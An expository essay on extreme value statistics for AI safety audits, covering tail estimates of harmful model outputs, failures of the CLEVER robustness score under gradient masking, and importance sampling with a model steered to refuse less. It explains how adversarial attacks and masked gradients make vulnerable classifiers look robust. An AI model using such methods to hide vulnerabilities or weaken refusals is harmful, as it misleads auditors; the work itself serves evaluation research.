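The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of three at one in 1,000, about where the test data end, and by a factor of about 20 at one in a million.

Holding σ fixed exaggerates the range somewhat, because the auditor estimates σ from the same 50 values, and an estimate of ξ that is too high tends to come with an estimate of σ that is too low. Accounting for this correlation with the usual large-sample approximation narrows the range to about 4.4σ to 51σ. But Belzile and Davison warn that maximum likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small samples, so the standard error of 0.14 may be too small.

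More data would help a lot if the curve is right. With 30,000 prompts and 1,500 exceedances, the standard error falls to 0.026. If σ is again held fixed, the one-in-a-million severity would lie between about 8.3σ and 14.5σ.

### Where does the tail begin?

An auditor limited to 1,000 prompts could get more exceedances by lowering the threshold. The top 20% would provide 200 exceedances and a standard error of 0.07 at ξ = 0, while the top 1% would provide 10 and a standard error of 0.32. But the generalized Pareto distribution describes only the far tail, and a lower threshold includes more ordinary outputs that may follow a different pattern. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the variance of the estimate but can increase its bias.

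Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. Ordinary values usually change gradually into extreme ones, so in their view there is no "correct threshold". In their simulations, they also picked the threshold that gave the most accurate estimate of the one-in-1,000 value, which is possible only when the true value is known. This threshold usually lay between the 87th and 90th percentiles, lower than in the example above, which used the top 5%.

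They also applied many of the methods to 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padua, Italy, between 1878 and 2016, to estimate the 100-year level, which a year's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding. The methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution used from 34 to 663 exceedances, and their estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their 100-year levels all fell between 108 and 125 millimeters. Another group of methods, most of which assume a heavy tail, gave levels from 48 to 348 millimeters. The lowest is clearly wrong, since at least 17 days in the record had more than 65 millimeters.

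The agreement within the first group is less reassuring for an AI auditor than it looks, because a 100-year level is hardly an extrapolation from a record of 139 summers. An auditor who estimates a one-in-a-million severity from 1,000 prompts is extrapolating to 1,000 times the sample size.

Even a curve that fits the data well can be inaccurate over such distances. The lognormal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply together, has a limiting ξ of zero. But Belzile and Davison found that a fit to its top 5% gives a ξ of about 0.25, even with a million exceedances. For this reason, the guarantee Gruffaz and colleagues prove for their method does not cover lognormal data.

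Knowing the limit would not help the auditor here, because the fitted shape (ξ = 0.25) gives a much better forecast than the limiting shape (ξ = 0), even though it describes the limit incorrectly. The one-in-a-million value of a standard lognormal distribution is about 116. A curve with ξ = 0 that matches the true tail at the top 5% puts this value at about 32, while the curve with ξ = 0.25 puts it at about 146.

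### A forecast that failed

In December 1999, more than 410 millimeters of rain fell in a day on the coast of Venezuela, and the resulting disaster killed an estimated 30,000 people. Coles and Pericchi (2003) report in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* that the rainfall was almost three times the previous record, and that earlier analyses with simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern.

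Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, compared several forecasts made from the earlier data. The traditional method fits a Gumbel law to each year's largest daily rainfall, which assumes that ξ is zero. On that assumption, a day like the one in 1999 would come about once in 17.6 million years. When they estimated ξ from the data, the figure fell to 4,280 years. A Bayesian calculation, which averages over plausible parameter values instead of using only the best estimates, gave 660 years.

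All three figures came from yearly maxima, so the drop from 17.6 million years to 660 is due entirely to how the analysts treated the tail. A more detailed Bayesian model that used daily data and allowed for two seasons gave about 130 years, or roughly a one-in-three chance of such a day in any 50-year period.

The same thing happened in Nicaragua, where Hurricane Mitch brought record volumes of water to Lake Managua in 1998. Sisson and colleagues calculated a return period of about 820,000 years with ξ fixed at zero and 916 years with ξ estimated. An auditor who assumes ξ = 0 gets a forecast that looks precise because it leaves out the main source of uncertainty. Estimating ξ does not remove that uncertainty, but an interval that includes it lets readers see it.

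### Failures that the sample does not contain

*A case study of a "Dragon-King"* (Sueveges and Davison, 2012) offers a further explanation of the Venezuelan failure, which is that a seasonally varying mixture of types of extreme rainfall could reasonably account for the data. A mixture is a problem for extrapolation because the largest values in a sample may all belong to one type, while a rarer type produces the worst cases.

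An AI system could have such a mixture of failures. Suppose that most bad outputs follow a generalized Pareto tail with ξ = 0, but one prompt in 10,000 sets off a different kind of failure with a severity 1,000σ above the threshold. A test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the second kind. If it does, an auditor who correctly estimates ξ from the other failures will put the one-in-a-million severity at 10.8σ, with an upper limit of 70σ, when the true figure is 1,000σ.

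The calculation would not reveal this problem to the auditor. A goodness-of-fit test measures how closely the curve matches the 50 exceedances, and the match would probably be good because all 50 come from the common kind of failure. The theorem still holds because it describes batches that grow without limit, and a batch of a million prompts would contain about 100 failures of the second kind. But 1,000 prompts do not reach the part of the tail where those failures predominate. An auditor who extrapolates from them assumes that the worst failures are more extreme versions of the ones already found.

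### Measuring tail shape in language models

An auditor can collect tens of thousands of new observations from a language model in a short time, which isn't possible with a river. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used this to test whether ξ can distinguish between models that look alike on simpler measures. It tested four open models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test set. Detoxify, a classifier that detects toxic language, then scored every continuation between 0 and 1.

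Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, that a pair of models had to meet before a difference in ξ could count:

1. The two models have practically equal average severities.
2. The averages of the worst tenth of their outputs are also practically equal.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. The Anderson-Darling test, a standard check of goodness of fit, does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
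5. Neither estimate of ξ changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

A pair that met all five conditions also needed non-overlapping 95% intervals for ξ and point estimates that differed by more than 0.10.

The standard error of ξ determines how much data such a comparison needs. To detect a true difference of Δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% rate of false alarms, each model needs at least

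$$n \ge \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1+\xi)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

exceedances. At ξ = 0 the numerator is about 15.7, so a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances. With the threshold at the top 5%, that means about 31,400 prompts per model, slightly more than the study used. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many. By the same formula, an auditor with 1,000 prompts per model could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56.

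Even these numbers are minimums, because the rule about overlapping intervals is stricter than the test behind the formula. Zhou tested the rule on simulated data with known values of ξ. It detected a difference of 0.10 less than half the time, and its detection rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 0.15.

Estimates of ξ can be unreliable when there is too little data. In a small pilot, Zhou ran Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts, first normally and then with random noise added to the numbers that represent the input text. The estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97, though the goodness-of-fit test passed comfortably in both cases. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916.

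The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition, so it failed the third gate. The standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference. The goodness-of-fit test could not reveal this imprecision because it checks whether some generalized Pareto curve fits the data, and many different curves fit so few points.

The larger runs produced a second false result. Detoxify scores can't exceed 1, so their true tail has a finite end and ξ cannot be positive. But with the threshold at the top 5%, the estimates of ξ for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails.

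The false reading comes from how the classifier converts an internal value into a probability. Most scores were close to zero, where each additional unit of the internal value multiplies the score by almost 2.7. A modest spread of internal values therefore becomes a very wide spread of scores, which looks like a heavy tail. Near 1, the conversion flattens out and the scores pile up, so with the threshold at the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo flipped to −1.01, roughly the value for scores spread evenly up to a fixed limit.

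The goodness-of-fit gate caught the problem for three of the four models, though Qwen2.5-3B passed. Zhou then converted each score s back to $\ln(s/(1-s))$, a scale with no upper or lower limit. On that scale, the estimates at the top 1% lay between −0.18 and zero, and all four models passed the goodness-of-fit test. (The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is only 300 exceedances, which is below the protocol's own minimum of 500.)

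Changing the scale moved ξ from around 1 to around 0, even though the outputs and the order of their scores stayed the same. The shape of the tail therefore depends partly on the scoring scale, so an auditor has to choose a suitable scale before extrapolating.

A third false result appeared on the corrected scale. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B met the first four conditions. Their estimates differed by 0.139 and their intervals did not overlap, so a study that used only this threshold could have reported the difference as a finding. No pair passed at the other four thresholds, and the stability gate rejected this pair because the estimate for Qwen2.5-3B changed too much at nearby thresholds. One pass in 30 comparisons is also about what chance might produce.

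No pair of models passed every test. At the 99th percentile, only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were similar enough on the simpler measures to compare. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou acknowledges that this does not show the two tails have the same shape, since the method would often miss a difference of that size. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile after collecting the data.

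To see whether Detoxify was the problem, Zhou rescored the same continuations by how improbable their wording was according to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four models under test. These scores have no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for every model at all three thresholds tried. The highest scores included computer code, website boilerplate and stray formatting marks, which are different kinds of text from ordinary prose. The sample again seems to be a mixture, visible this time because it was large enough to include the unusual text.

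The evidence comes from one benchmark, two kinds of scorer and four fairly small models, so tail shape may be more informative elsewhere. The protocol has also not yet confirmed a real difference between language models; it has detected true differences only in simulated data that exactly followed a generalized Pareto distribution.

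## Did the CLEVER score find the worst case for image classifiers?

Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to estimate how much an image can change before any attack could make a classifier give a different answer. It uses extreme value theory to estimate a worst case that nobody can compute directly for a large network. An attack can prove that a score is too high, for example by succeeding at a distance of 2 when the score is 3.

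### The guarantee behind the score

A classifier assigns each class a number and picks the class with the highest number. Suppose it labels a picture $x_0$ "cat", and an attacker wants the label to be "dog". Let the margin g(x) be the cat number minus the dog number for a picture x. The classifier cannot label x "dog" while g(x) is positive.

If the margin is 2, and no change to the picture can lower it by more than 10 per unit of distortion, the attacker needs a distortion of at least 0.2. The 10 in this example is a Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves, over a stated region. Write L for the Lipschitz constant of the margin and ‖δ‖ for the size of a change δ. Then

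$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge g(x_0) - L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive for every change smaller than $g(x_0)/L$, so this ratio is a lower bound on the minimum distortion for the label "dog". The smallest such ratio across all wrong labels gives a bound that covers every one of them. The bound doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the change, so it also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

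L is the largest gradient norm (the length of the gradient) in the region, which Weng and colleagues take to be a ball of radius R around the picture. Slopes outside the ball could be steeper, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R.

The bound is cautious even when L is exact, because the steepest slope in the ball may lie far from the picture or lead away from "dog". The attacker then needs a larger change than $g(x_0)/L$, so an estimate of L can be somewhat too low without making the bound false.

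### How CLEVER estimates L

For one picture and one target class, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient norm of the margin at each point.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull law to them by maximum likelihood, and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.
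6. Divide $g(x_0)$ by this estimate, and report the result or 5, whichever is smaller.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull law because it is the limit law with a finite upper endpoint. If L is finite, it is the upper endpoint of the distribution of gradient norms.

The procedure takes 512,000 gradients for one picture and one wrong label. At the speeds Weng and colleagues measured on one graphics card, that is about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, two networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They found that 50 or 100 batches of gradients usually gave similar scores. Because ImageNet has a thousand classes, covering every wrong label would take about 511 million gradients per picture at the full setting. Weng and colleagues computed this version of the score only for two collections with ten classes each.

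The CLEVER score divides the margin by L, so underestimating L makes the classifier look safer than it is. With a margin of 2 and a true L of 10, the guaranteed radius is 0.2. Estimating L at 4 gives a radius of 0.5, and adversarial examples may exist between 0.2 and 0.5.

The largest gradient norm in a sample can't exceed the true L, so if an auditor used it directly, any error would be an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction. The fitted endpoint is at or above all 500 maxima, so it raises the estimate, but not necessarily by enough.

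### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks on 11 networks. The stronger attack for Euclidean distance was Carlini and Wagner's, which uses gradients to search for the smallest change that gives the wrong label. It succeeded on every picture they tried. The table shows some of the averages. The "least likely" target is the class the network gave the lowest probability, and the "runner-up" is the wrong class it gave the highest probability.

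| Network | Target | Average CLEVER score | Average distortion of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | least likely | 0.357 | 0.767 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | least likely | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| MNIST-CNN | least likely | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| MNIST-BReLU | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST-MLP | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-MLP | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

(MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR is a collection of small color photographs.)

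In the last three rows, the average of the supposed lower bounds is higher than the average distortion at which the attack succeeded. This could not happen with true lower bounds, because each picture's bound would be no higher than its own attack distortion. Across 11 networks and three kinds of target, CLEVER's average exceeded the attack's in five of 33 comparisons, including all three for MNIST-BReLU.

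For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted the pictures on which the score exceeded the attack's distortion. With Euclidean distance, this happened on at most 4% of pictures for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on 15% to 25% for Inception-v3, depending on the target. They note that the excess was fairly small in these cases. When they measured distance by the largest change to any one pixel value, the score did not exceed the attack's distortion on any picture.

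These percentages are minimums, since a better attack could raise them but never lower them.

An older method did much worse than CLEVER. In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed a way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable from the slopes between pairs of random points. Like CLEVER, it uses extreme value theory. Weng and colleagues call this method SLOPE and tried it on the smaller networks. For MNIST-MLP with the least likely target, SLOPE gave an average safe distance of 8.028, although the attack succeeded at 2.575. CLEVER's average was 1.409.

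A rough calculation explains much of this error. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, and the slope in a random direction in 784 dimensions is typically only about 1/28 of the steepest slope (28 is the square root of 784). Even if the margin were perfectly linear, the steepest of 512,000 random directions would have a slope of only about a sixth of L. CLEVER avoids this problem because the gradient gives the steepest direction at each point, but it still has to find the point where the slope is steepest.

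### Steep regions too thin to sample

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network for which the search for that point fails. The network is an ordinary, vulnerable classifier with an added first step that rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The classifier works almost as before, and so do adversarial examples. But its output now stays constant while a pixel value moves between two multiples and changes only when the value crosses one, so the gradient at a random point is almost always zero. If all 512,000 sampled gradients were zero, the CLEVER score would indicate that the classifier's answer hardly depends on the picture.

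CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. The 512,000 samples of an MNIST picture contain about 400 million pixel values. If the ramps take up one trillionth of each pixel's range, the chance that any of these values lands on a ramp is about 0.04%, so CLEVER would almost always report its maximum of 5. A correct calculation would guarantee almost nothing, because the slope on a ramp is about a trillion times the original slope.

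Real networks can produce the same effect by accident. Some contain units whose output levels off for large inputs, and a computer may then round a tiny gradient to exactly zero. Goodfellow uses the broader term gradient masking for anything that makes gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, whether or not the developer intended it. Gradient masking also makes attacks fail, so a failed attack and a high CLEVER score can both make the same vulnerable network look robust.

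The user gets no warning when this happens. As Goodfellow pointed out, CLEVER only estimates a bound, so a good score may mean either that the network is robust or that the samples missed the steep regions.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know what each layer does. If the designers have put a rounding step in front of the network, the algorithm can still round each sampled picture but leave the rounding step out when it computes the gradient. This technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, relies on the fact that rounding barely changes a picture.

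They tested it on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, with 100 pictures. The average score for a random target class was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 when they cut each color value from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 when they compressed the pictures. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a perturbation of 0.528 on the same pictures. Neither transformation inflated the score, though both would have with ordinary gradients.

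They also answered the point about rounding errors. CLEVER uses the numbers a network computes before converting them to probabilities, which avoids one common place where gradients vanish. It also takes gradients at many points around the picture, so it is likely to get past masking that affects only the picture's immediate neighborhood.

This reply deals with masking that the designers know about. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it and perhaps get reasonable estimates. The remaining problem is masking that nobody has noticed, and MNIST-BReLU may be an example. Its units stop responding when their input falls below zero or rises above a cap, so random points may well have deceptively small gradients. Weng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

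The follow-up also proposed a second-order score, for networks smooth enough to have a well-defined curvature. It replaces the straight-line bound with

$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge g(x_0) - b\,\|\delta\| - \frac{a}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

where b is the gradient norm at the picture itself, which one can compute exactly, and a is the largest curvature in the ball. Solving for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero gives a safe radius of $(-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\,g(x_0)})/a$. On a small CIFAR network, with the least likely target, the average second-order score was 0.051 and the ordinary score was 0.057, while the attack needed 0.310. Neither average was false, and neither version was consistently better. But the second-order score still estimates a maximum, a, from random samples, so a thin region of high curvature would defeat it in the same way.

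### Random search in 784 dimensions

Goodfellow's staircase is artificial, but random sampling can also miss the maximum of a smooth function with many inputs. Neither Goodfellow nor Weng and colleagues calculate the size of this effect, though it follows from simple geometry.

Suppose the gradient norm has one smooth peak inside the ball. Near the peak, the drop in the gradient norm is proportional to the square of the distance from the peak. A sample therefore comes within t of the maximum only if it lands within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ of the peak. In d dimensions, the volume of that neighborhood is proportional to $(\sqrt{t})^d = t^{d/2}$, and so is the chance that a sample lands in it. The best of n samples typically comes within the t for which this chance is about 1/n, so the remaining gap shrinks as $n^{-2/d}$.

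*Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) proves an upper bound with the same rate for random search on a class of smooth functions. Halving the gap requires $2^{d/2}$ times as many samples, which is twice as many in two dimensions. For an MNIST image, with d = 784, the factor is $2^{392}$, a number with 119 digits.

CLEVER extrapolates to avoid taking that many samples. Its choice of a reverse Weibull law is correct for a smooth peak, where the chance of a sample falling within $t$ of the maximum is proportional to $t^{d/2}$. *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026) finds a Weibull limit for the gap in high dimensions even when every measurement contains random error. The difficulty is that the shape parameter is −2/d, or about −0.0026 for MNIST. This is almost indistinguishable from zero, and a tail with shape zero has no end.

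The formula in the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.045 for an estimate of ξ from 500 exceedances, roughly 17 times the magnitude of ξ itself. The endpoint of the tail lies σ/|ξ| above the threshold, which is 392σ at the true value of ξ. An estimate one standard error too low, near −0.05, would put the endpoint only about 20σ above the threshold. CLEVER fits batch maxima instead of exceedances, but it has to estimate the same shape from the same kind of data.

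The Dutch statistician Laurens de Haan suggested in 1981 that one should not estimate the shape at all, since the dimension determines it. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, gives the resulting interval. Turned around for a maximum, it starts at the largest value found, $M_1$, and with $M_2$ as the second largest, its upper end is

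$$M_1 + \frac{M_1-M_2}{(1-p)^{-2/d}-1}.$$

For a large enough sample, this interval contains the true maximum with probability 1 − p. At 95% confidence, it extends 19 times the gap between the two largest values when the input has two dimensions, about 7,600 times that gap when it has 784, and about 1.5 million times for a standard ImageNet picture, which has 150,528. An auditor could use the interval to report accurately how little the sample determines about the maximum.

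de Carvalho tested the method on six functions of two variables. One of them, the Easom function, is nearly flat except for a narrow hole that goes down to −1. On average over 1,000 trials, the lowest of 10,000 random values was only −0.33, and the lower end of the 95% interval averaged −4.5. With 500,000 values, the lowest averaged −0.96. Narrow features are therefore hard to find even in two dimensions.

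In *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas examined whether statistics can make up for the missing samples. They concluded that random search cannot guarantee a reasonably accurate answer when the dimension is large, and found that statistical estimates of the optimum suffer from the same curse of dimensionality.

The rate $n^{-2/d}$ may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that the samples are already dense. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, studied searches in a cube with sides of length 1. The classical formula gives about 9 billion random points for a 90% chance of landing within 0.1 of a hidden target in ten dimensions. They showed that the true number is larger, because part of a typical target's neighborhood lies outside the cube.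 They count a problem as high-dimensional when the number of samples is far below $2^d$, and the classical rates do not apply to such problems. CLEVER's 512,000 samples, or about $2^{19}$, are far below the $2^{784}$ for MNIST.

Points drawn evenly from a ball in many dimensions rarely land near its center, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface. Half of the points in a 784-dimensional ball of radius 5 are more than 4.99 from the center, and the chance that a random point lies within 2.5 of the center is $2^{-784}$. The attack on MNIST-MLP succeeded at an average distance of about 2.6. If the algorithm draws its points evenly from the ball, as Weng and colleagues describe, it practically never measures a gradient on the attacker's path.

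A better search method would not remove the problem without further assumptions. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (Malherbe and Vayatis, 2017) considers methods that evaluate a function $n$ times and can use earlier results to choose each point. For any such method, there are functions with finite Lipschitz constants on which it misses the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A known limit on how fast the function can change makes a guarantee possible, but in $d$ dimensions the worst-case error then shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. CLEVER searches for the maximum gradient norm, so it would need a known limit on the curvature for such a guarantee. The second-order score estimates the curvature, so it would need a known limit on how fast the curvature changes.

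Malherbe and Vayatis point out that the functions behind their worst-case rate are narrow spikes on an almost constant background, which have little practical interest. The smooth-peak calculation shows how slowly more samples help, but not how large the gap was to begin with. If the gradient norm varied by only 1% across the ball, the first sample would already be good enough. The size of the gap depends on the network, so it has to be measured.

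### Networks made of flat pieces

Most image classifiers are not smooth. They use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. These units divide the space of pictures into many regions. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, so the network is a linear function and its gradient is constant.

Weng and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gradient norm of a ReLU network with one hidden layer takes only finitely many values. If the layer has U units, and U is no larger than the number of inputs, there are at most $2^U$ values. They also prove that the guarantee $g(x_0)/L$ still holds for such networks. But they do not discuss a problem that the first result causes for the estimate of L.

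The steepest piece usually fills a positive share of the ball, so a random sample has a positive chance of landing there and giving exactly L. As batches grow, the batch maximum almost certainly equals L, so its distribution collapses to a single point. Shifting or rescaling the maximum cannot turn that into a reverse Weibull distribution. CLEVER justifies its curve with the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, which does not apply here because it requires a limit that is not a single point.

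So if any sample lands in the steepest piece, the largest sampled gradient norm is already exact and needs no extrapolation. Otherwise, the samples may contain no information about how steep that piece is. Suppose the steepest piece fills one ten-millionth of the ball and has a gradient norm of 10, while no other piece exceeds 4. CLEVER's 512,000 samples would miss it about 95% of the time. The fit would then probably put L near 4, which gives the false radius of 0.5 from the earlier example.

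A deep network has so many pieces that its gradient norms look continuous, so a smooth curve may fit the sampled values very well. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between a fitted curve and the data. At the 5% level, the lowest pass rate for any network and target was 93.3%, for MNIST-BReLU with the least likely target. In that case, the average score was 3.312, but the attack succeeded at 2.349. Like the goodness-of-fit tests in the previous section, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test cannot detect a steeper piece that the samples missed.

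The pass rates were also too high. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of samples even when the curve is exactly right, but for several networks it rejected none. This is probably because the standard test assumes a curve chosen in advance, whereas CLEVER fits its curve to the same 500 maxima being tested.

### Could the score still rank networks?

A score that fails as a bound might still show which of two networks is more robust. Weng and colleagues suggest this use when they treat higher scores as a sign that a defense works. Readers can check this in their tables, which include four defended networks and the undefended versions, each with three kinds of target.

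In 9 of these 12 comparisons, CLEVER and the attack's Euclidean distortion moved in the same direction. Both rose for defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack, and both fell when CIFAR-CNN got capped units. The three disagreements all involve MNIST-BReLU. For the least likely target, the capped units raised the average score from 1.257 to 3.312, while the distortion the attack needed fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. A developer who relied on CLEVER would have concluded that this defense more than doubled the safe distance.

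CLEVER scores also did not always rank architectures in the same order as attack distortions. For the least likely target, ResNet-50 required a larger attack distortion than Inception-v3 (0.767 against 0.628) but had a lower score (0.357 against 0.524). The attack may have come closer to the true minimum on one network than on the other, which could explain the mismatch. With MNIST-BReLU, however, the attack shows that the score was wrong. CLEVER can help compare similar networks, but it is least reliable for judging defenses that change the gradients.

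### Bounds that err on the safe side

A guarantee requires a value for L that is certain to be high enough. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review the methods that provide one in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. They describe extreme value methods such as CLEVER as scalable and often close to the observed slopes, but note that these methods provide no formal certificates.

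The simplest certified method multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together can stretch it by at most 12. The result is usually far too high for a deep network, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. More elaborate methods take the structure of the network into account:

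- Fast-Lip, from Weng and others, works out which ReLUs cannot switch on or off inside the ball and bounds the effect of the rest.
- LipSDP replaces each unit with a looser condition on its slope and finds the best bound under those conditions with semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method.
- LipMIP encodes the on and off states of the ReLUs as whole numbers in an optimization problem and finds the exact constant, if it finishes.

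Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, used LipMIP to measure how far sampling falls short. They trained small ReLU networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. One sampling method drew points uniformly and kept the largest gradient norm. The other divided the input space into regions and drew more points from those that had already produced large or widely varying gradients, but it also favored regions it had rarely sampled. The table shows the errors relative to the exact constant.

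| Units in each hidden layer | Samples | Uniform sampling | Non-uniform sampling | LipSDP upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | −0.007% | −0.007% | +30.7% |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | −0.3% | −0.3% | +32.2% |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | −20.7% | −17.0% | +37.1% |

All three networks have 784 inputs, so the number of inputs alone does not determine the error. The number of pieces probably matters more. A layer of 8 ReLUs has at most 256 combinations of on and off, and a few thousand samples can cover the common ones, whereas 40 ReLUs have up to about a trillion combinations.

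On the largest network, an L that is 20.7% too low gives a safe radius 26% too large, so an attacker might fool the network with a change certified as safe. An L that is 37.1% too high gives a radius 27% too small, which understates the network's robustness but never certifies an unsafe change.

These figures are the best of five runs, so a typical run of either sampling method was probably no better. However, Nazarov and colleagues used the largest sampled value without fitting a curve. CLEVER's extrapolation, which they did not test, might have recovered part of the 20.7%.

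On the network with two layers of 20 units, the exact calculation was the fastest method, taking 6 seconds compared with 12 for uniform sampling and 45 for non-uniform sampling. On the two smaller networks, uniform sampling was faster than the exact calculation, but only by about one second on one and five seconds on the other. Sampling is most useful on networks that are too large for the exact method, where there is no exact value to measure its error against.

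On a network with five hidden layers of 8 units, for example, LipMIP did not finish within its five-minute limit. Both sampling methods found a largest value of 94.1, and LipSDP gave an upper bound of 429.1. Nazarov and colleagues take the difference as evidence that LipSDP's bound is very loose, but it could equally mean that 100,000 samples missed the steepest pieces. With a margin of 2, the guaranteed radius would be 0.021 if the sampled value is right, but LipSDP's bound guarantees only 0.0047.

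That network has just 40 hidden units. According to Nazarov and colleagues, the best certified methods can handle shallow networks with hundreds of units per layer, which are still far smaller than many networks in use.

Developers can avoid estimating the Lipschitz constant by building a network with a known one. Luo and colleagues describe ways to keep every layer from enlarging the difference between two inputs, so the whole network cannot enlarge it either. The margin between two of the network's outputs then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean distance. A lead of 2 over every other class therefore guarantees, without any sampling, that no input change smaller than about 1.4 can alter the classification. An auditor who receives an ordinary finished network does not have this option.

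## Can an audit measure failures too rare to appear in its sample?

Suppose an auditor already knows which prompt to worry about and wants to measure its elicitation probability, which is one in 10,000. With direct sampling, the obvious method, the auditor sends the prompt 500 times and divides the number of harmful outputs by 500. With 95% probability, none of the outputs is harmful and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least one in 500, which is at least 20 times too high, so no possible result is close to the truth. An estimate with a typical error of 10% would take about a million outputs.

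Engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate how often a structure will fail. One of their standard methods is importance sampling, in which they sample from a distribution altered to make failures common, then correct the estimate for this change.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives output x to the prompt, and q(x) the probability that an altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The auditor draws n outputs from the altered model and estimates the elicitation probability as

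$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The weight of an output x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful output 2,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

For example, suppose only one reply to the prompt is harmful. The original model gives it once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it once in five, so its weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model will be harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. The estimate will usually be within 18% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million outputs to be as precise.

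The auditor can compute the weights because a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the models compound. If the original model gives each token in a 200-token reply 1.05 times the probability that the altered model does, the reply's weight is about 17,000. A few weights of that size can dominate the sum and make the estimate erratic, so the altered model should fail often but otherwise stay close to the original.

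The ideal altered model would produce only the original's harmful outputs, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so a single output would be enough to calculate it exactly. Sampling from this model is generally infeasible, so the auditor has to approximate it.

### A test on five models

Angell and colleagues tried this on the five models and 313 harmful requests from their brute-force counts. Those counts had shown that the ranking of models can depend on the number of outputs per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 outputs. But the counts required more than 3 million outputs per model.

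Angell and colleagues made each altered model by adjusting the original's internal values as it ran, so that it refused less often. They kept the two models close by blending their token probabilities and by letting the original finish replies that the altered model had begun. They used an automated search on 10% of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each of these, then used the same setting for every request.

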